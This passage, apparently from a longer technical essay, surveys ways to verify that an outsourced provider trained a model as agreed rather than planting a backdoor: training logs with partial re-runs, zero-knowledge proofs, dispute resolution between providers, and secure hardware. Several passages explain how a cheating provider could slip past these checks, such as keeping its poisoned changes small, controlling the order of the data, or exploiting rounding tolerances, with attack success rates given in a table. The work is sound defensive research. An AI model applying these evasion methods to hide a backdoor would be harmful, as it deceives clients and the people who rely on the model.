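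The preprint also says that providers "follow the training protocol prescribed by users" while altering part of the users' data. The abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, has the same tension. It describes a semi-honest setting with "adherence to prescribed training protocols", then warns that adversaries may poison the training data. The main change is in the claimed improvements, which went from 5.4, 1.6 and 11.9 points to 4.4, 1.7 and 10.6. The new figures for CLIP and LLaVA match the average leads over SEER in the preprint's tables.

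If the poison is in the dataset that the client sends out, both providers will learn the same backdoor, and their models would have no disagreement for the method to find. This is a problem for one reading that the abstract alone allows, in which the providers really are semi-honest and an outsider poisons the data.

### Which label fits the providers

There is a reasonable case for calling these providers semi-honest. Cryptographers judge a party's conduct against a particular protocol, and we can treat the comparison of the two models as the protocol. Each provider's input is then a finished model, and its instructions are to hand over the weights and let the client examine them. A provider that follows these instructions with a backdoored model is semi-honest, or augmented semi-honest if it replaced a clean model at the start. On this reading, the promise not to interfere means, for example,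 that the provider won't submit a clean model for inspection and then deliver a different one.

However, the provider isn't free to choose the model. The client prescribed the data, architecture and settings, and it compares the models to check whether the providers used them. Treating the model as a free input leaves that check out of the protocol. The label "semi-honest" also misleads readers who know the term from cryptography, because the provider doesn't train as agreed and the method doesn't protect confidentiality.

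Under the training contract, a provider that poisons the client's data or edits the weights is **malicious**, the term Jia and colleagues use. "Covert" describes its motives better, because it cheats only in the hope of not being caught, but that label requires a stated minimum chance of exposure whatever the provider does. Lie Detector's detection rates don't establish such a minimum, because they are for attackers who made no attempt to evade it. The preprint also assumes limits on its providers, such as their ignorance of the detector, which a threat model can list under the attacker's knowledge and capabilities without calling the attacker honest.

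## Checking that the agreed training was carried out

Cryptographers have a general remedy for malicious parties, which is to make them prove that they followed the protocol rather than to search the result for damage. In 1987, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed how to turn a protocol that is secure against semi-honest parties into one that is secure against malicious parties. With every message it sends, each party has to prove that it computed the message as the protocol prescribes. The proofs are zero-knowledge, so the other parties can check them without learning the private inputs behind the message.

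### What carries over to training

The conversion needs honest random numbers, fixed inputs and a check on every step. In outsourced training, the client can handle the first two by choosing the random seed and recording a hash of its images and of the starting weights. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and finding a second file with the same hash is infeasible. For the check on every step, the provider has to show that each new set of weights follows from the previous one.

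Secrecy matters less here than in the original setting, because the client already has the images and will receive the weights. But the client needs a check that takes far less work than the training itself, and the 1987 result doesn't guarantee one.

With such a check, the client no longer has to assume its provider is semi-honest. A malicious provider can still refuse to finish the job, but otherwise it can do only what a semi-honest one could.

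### Training logs and partial re-runs

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, have the provider keep a log that someone else can re-run in part.

1. During training, the provider saves the weights every k steps, along with the settings, the list of images in each batch and hashes of those images.
2. The verifier checks where the starting weights came from.
3. For each pass through the data, the verifier picks the intervals in which the weights changed most and re-runs them from the saved weights.
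4. It accepts an interval if its own result lies within a distance δ of the weights in the log.

Suppose the sign company's training takes 60 passes of 400 steps each. The provider saves the weights every 40 steps, which divides each pass into ten intervals, and the company re-runs one interval from each pass. This check takes a tenth of the computing power of the full training. If that is still too much for the company, it has to hire an auditor that it trusts more than the provider.

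The 2021 paper mainly considers an attacker who steals a finished model and forges a training log to claim it, which takes less work than training a model. Honest training tends to change the weights in small steps, so large jumps are the best place to look for a forgery. But a provider that plants a backdoor does nearly all of the honest training and adds a little poisoned training. It knows how the verifier picks intervals to check, so it could presumably avoid a check by keeping the poisoned changes small.

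All seven authors co-wrote a critical follow-up, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). In *Verde* (2025), Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues say that such logs lack rigorous guarantees, that researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks, and that the method may suit only low-value tasks.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) picks the intervals at random after the provider has committed to its log. A committee of auditors, most of whom must be honest, then re-runs them. In a test that trained 24.9 million of a language model's 4 billion weights, a five-member committee checking 5% of the run increased computation by 14.3%. That is surprisingly low, given that five members who each re-run 5% of the steps together repeat a quarter of the run.

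If auditors check 5% of the intervals, a provider that cheats in only one has a 5% chance of facing a check in that interval, so Su and colleagues also require a deposit, which the provider can lose if a check fails. In their example, the deposit has to be about $493 at that rate and $2,436 if the auditors check 1% of the intervals. Covert security uses the same reasoning, but with the provider's reputation at stake instead of money. The right deposit depends on what the provider gains from cheating, though, and the sign company can't know what someone might pay for a backdoor in its sign reader.

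In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) move most of the checking to the provider's own machines. A program there signs fingerprints of the weights and the data at every step, and the system re-runs random steps during training. With a model of 2.02 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The client needs very little computing power. However, the practical version relies on the assumption that the provider can't alter or imitate a deliberately obscured program on a machine it controls. Liu and Sharma's security proof replaces this assumption with a cryptographic one, but this makes the system slower.

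### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training relies only on standard cryptographic assumptions, not on a trusted auditor or a second provider. The provider first commits to the data and the starting weights, so that it can't change them later. For each step, it proves that it computed the network's outputs, the gradients and the new weights correctly. It can then fold the proofs for all the steps into one. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes these proofs from proofs of inference, which show that a particular model gave a particular answer, and from audit proofs, which show that training had some property, for instance that the provider added the promised amount of noise.

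In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the client can check the final proof for a whole run in about 0.18 seconds on a laptop. The provider has to do much more work, even though the method trains only a small add-on to the model, called an adapter. Proving one step takes 16.8 seconds with a small adapter and 31.2 seconds with one twice the size, so proving 10,000 steps takes about 47 hours with the smaller one.

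Proofs that cover every weight have mostly been limited to small networks. *zkDL* (2023) reported proving each step in less than a second for a network with 10 million parameters. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), another system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image network. At that rate, the sign company's 24,000 steps would take about 250 days to prove. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself.

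Liang and colleagues reach 13 billion parameters by proving a model's test score rather than how it was trained. The provider commits to the finished weights, an auditor then picks test examples, and the provider proves what score the weights achieve on them. For the main operations of the largest model, this takes 131 seconds, however long the training took. They assume a malicious provider and an auditor that is semi-honest in the cryptographic sense, so the proof has to keep the weights secret.

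That is useful to a regulator who isn't allowed to see the model. The sign company has the weights and can run its own tests, so the proof is no more useful to it than the accuracy test, which a model with a backdoor passes.

### Finding the first step on which two providers differ

Arun and colleagues' system, Verde, has at least two providers do the whole job and uses their disagreement to find the culprit.

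1. Each provider sends a hash of its final weights. If the hashes match, the client accepts the model.
2. If they differ, each provider sends hashes of the weights at, say, 20 points in the run. A referee finds the first point at which the two lists differ.
3. The providers re-run only the interval before that point and send hashes for 20 points within it. They repeat this until they reach a single training step.
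4. Both list the operations in that step, such as multiplying two matrices, with hashes of what went in and what came out. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
5. The referee checks that operation against the client's specification and, if necessary, performs it. At most one provider can be right.

With the sign company's 24,000 steps, the disputed interval shrinks to 1,200 steps, then 60, then 3, and the next round finds the step. If N is the number of intervals in each round, the providers re-run at most

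1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

of the training, or about 5% for N = 20. A single operation can take a hundredth of the computing resources of the full model, so the client can be the referee.

Verde needs only one honest provider, while RTTD's statistical test needs about six. But if all the providers return the same poisoned model, no dispute arises and the client accepts it. If they all cheat in different ways, Verde's referee exposes all but one and accepts the last one's wrong result.

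### Why honest providers get different weights

Step 1 works only if two honest providers get exactly the same weights, which they usually don't on ordinary hardware. A computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because the sum rounds down to 100 both times, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics processors split long sums into parts calculated in parallel, and different models of processor split them differently.

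Differences between repeated training runs start small and grow. For the proof-of-learning paper, Jia and colleagues repeated the training of an image classifier with the same starting weights, settings and order of images. The two finished models were about 95% as far apart as two independently trained models. When they re-ran single steps, the gap was about 0.1% of that distance. Software settings that force repeatable calculations reduced the gap between finished models from 95% to 57%, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

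Verde solves the problem with a software library that fixes the order of additions on every machine. On a suitable graphics processor, the library made training a 1-billion-parameter language model take 67% longer and fine-tuning an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model take 126% longer. Two providers that both fine-tune this way use about 4.5 times the computing time of one ordinary run. The library handles only one processor per provider, which rules out most large training runs.

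Another method, from 2024, calculates with extra digits and records how the first provider rounded in doubtful cases, so that the second can round the same way. Arun and colleagues say that the method slows training by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 and stores 18 megabytes per step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. That would come to 432 gigabytes over 24,000 steps.

The third option is to accept small differences, as proof-of-learning does with its distance δ. δ must be large enough for all honest providers to pass the check, but a dishonest provider can use the same margin. Su and colleagues tested whether a provider could change the model's answers to selected examples while staying within the tolerance of a check modeled on proof-of-learning. The table shows the share of these answers that the provider changed.

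| Steps between saved weights | BERT-large (text classifier) | Qwen3-4B (language model) | ResNet-152 (image classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

Longer intervals between checkpoints save storage but require a wider tolerance, which benefits the provider. The accuracy test would not have helped, since in a separate test a provider changed all ten of the ResNet-152 answers it targeted and overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

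Su and colleagues' check, which compares gradients instead of weights, kept the rate at 0% throughout. They designed both the check and the attack, so this result is weaker evidence than the failures of the older method. The attack was also easier than planting a backdoor, because the provider only had to change answers the model was nearly undecided about. Making the model misread every stop sign that has a yellow square on it presumably takes a larger change.

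The same attack succeeded 64% of the time against a version of RTTD, even though six of the seven providers were honest. But the test used a language model, and RTTD's distance measure was designed for classifiers.

### Secure hardware

With secure hardware, nobody has to repeat the training to check it, so rounding differences don't matter. The hardware provides a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's operator can't read or change. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on current chips. The hardware encrypts the memory and the links between processors. When a program starts, the hardware produces a signed measurement of the software, and the signature can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. Before sending any data, a client can compare this measurement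 with that of the program it expects.

The sign company would inspect a training program, or have someone inspect it, and send its images only to a machine that has loaded that exact program. The measurement covers only the software loaded at the start, so the program itself has to check the hashes of the images and sign the finished weights.

This protection added 10% to 13% overhead when training language models with 41 billion and about 43 billion parameters on a machine with eight graphics processors. In their paper on RTTD, Jia and colleagues dismiss both secure hardware and cryptographic proofs because they consider the overhead prohibitive. That still seems right for the proofs, but not for hardware that adds 13%.

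The client has to trust the chip makers and hope that nobody gets around the protection. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in this business and state that they measured only speed, not whether the protection holds. Su and colleagues cite recent work showing that AI programs in trusted hardware can still be vulnerable to attacks through the processor or the host machine. A provider also has the machine in its own building, so it has more opportunities to attack than someone working remotely.

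Secure hardware also keeps the provider from reading the images, which the other methods don't do. Verde also gives the images to a second provider, and OVIG gives the auditors whatever they need for a re-run.

| Method | What the client relies on | Largest model reported in 2025 or 2026 | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log with partial re-runs | Honest auditors, or a protected program on the provider's machine | 4 billion parameters, of which 24.9 million trained; 2.02 billion for a whole model | 14% more computing; up to 19% more time |
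| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Cryptographic assumptions | An adapter for a language model | 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step |
| Dispute resolution | At least one honest provider | 8 billion parameters, with only an adapter trained | About 4.5 times one ordinary run |
| Secure hardware | The chip makers and the inspected program | About 43 billion parameters | 10% to 13% |

The two methods with the least overhead also require the client to trust something besides cryptography, such as a committee or a chip. Relying on cryptography alone adds far more overhead and, for now, is mostly limited to small networks and adapters.

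### What a perfect proof leaves open

Even a flawless proof covers only the steps from the agreed inputs to the final weights, so the model can still have a backdoor if a stranger poisoned the sign company's images. With the log in Liu and Sharma's system, a client can check afterwards whether a particular example was used in training. If the company later discovers the yellow square, it can confirm that the poisoned images were in the run and trace them to their source.

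Starting weights raise the same problem one stage earlier. Proof-of-learning requires a separate proof for a pre-trained model, another for any model that it came from, and so on back to random weights. Each proof shows how someone trained a model, but not that the data were clean. For models that supposedly started from random weights, the verifier tests whether each layer's weights have the expected distribution. In one experiment, the weights failed this test after about seven training steps, when the model was still barely better than guessing. But Goldwasser and colleagues have shown that for some simple networks, no efficient test can tell specially chosen random weights from ordinary ones. The client can avoid this problem by supplying the starting weights itself.

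A less obvious gap in proof-of-learning is that the provider chooses and records the order of the images. The verifier checks that the provider followed the recorded order, but not that the order was random. Since the order alone can be enough to plant a backdoor, a provider could pass every check with a backdoored model. Su and colleagues close this gap by having the client publish the order, random seeds, learning rates and number format before training starts.

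### How the client's needs differ from those of scanning

| | Scanning the finished model | Checking the training |
|---|---|---|
| When the client has to prepare | After delivery | Before training starts |
| What the provider has to supply | The weights | A log, a proof, a second run or special hardware |
| What the client has to specify | Nothing about the training | Every setting that could affect the weights |
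| Clean images for testing | Usually a few per class | None |
| Assumption about the trigger | It leaves a particular trace | None |
| Backdoor from data that a stranger poisoned | Can find it | Can't find it |

Someone who downloads a finished model can only scan it, because nobody can log a training run after it ends. A scan can also take little compute, and it requires no help from the provider.

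A client that hires a provider can choose to check the training, and the case for doing so is strongest when the provider knows the scanners. Such a provider can hide the trace they look for, but it still has to deviate from the agreed steps to plant the backdoor. This applies even to Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors, if the client fixes the random numbers and the check has no tolerance that the provider can exploit.

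The sign company has reason to do both. If MM-BD flags "speed limit" in a model whose training passed a reliable check, the company can stop investigating the provider and look for yellow squares in its own images.
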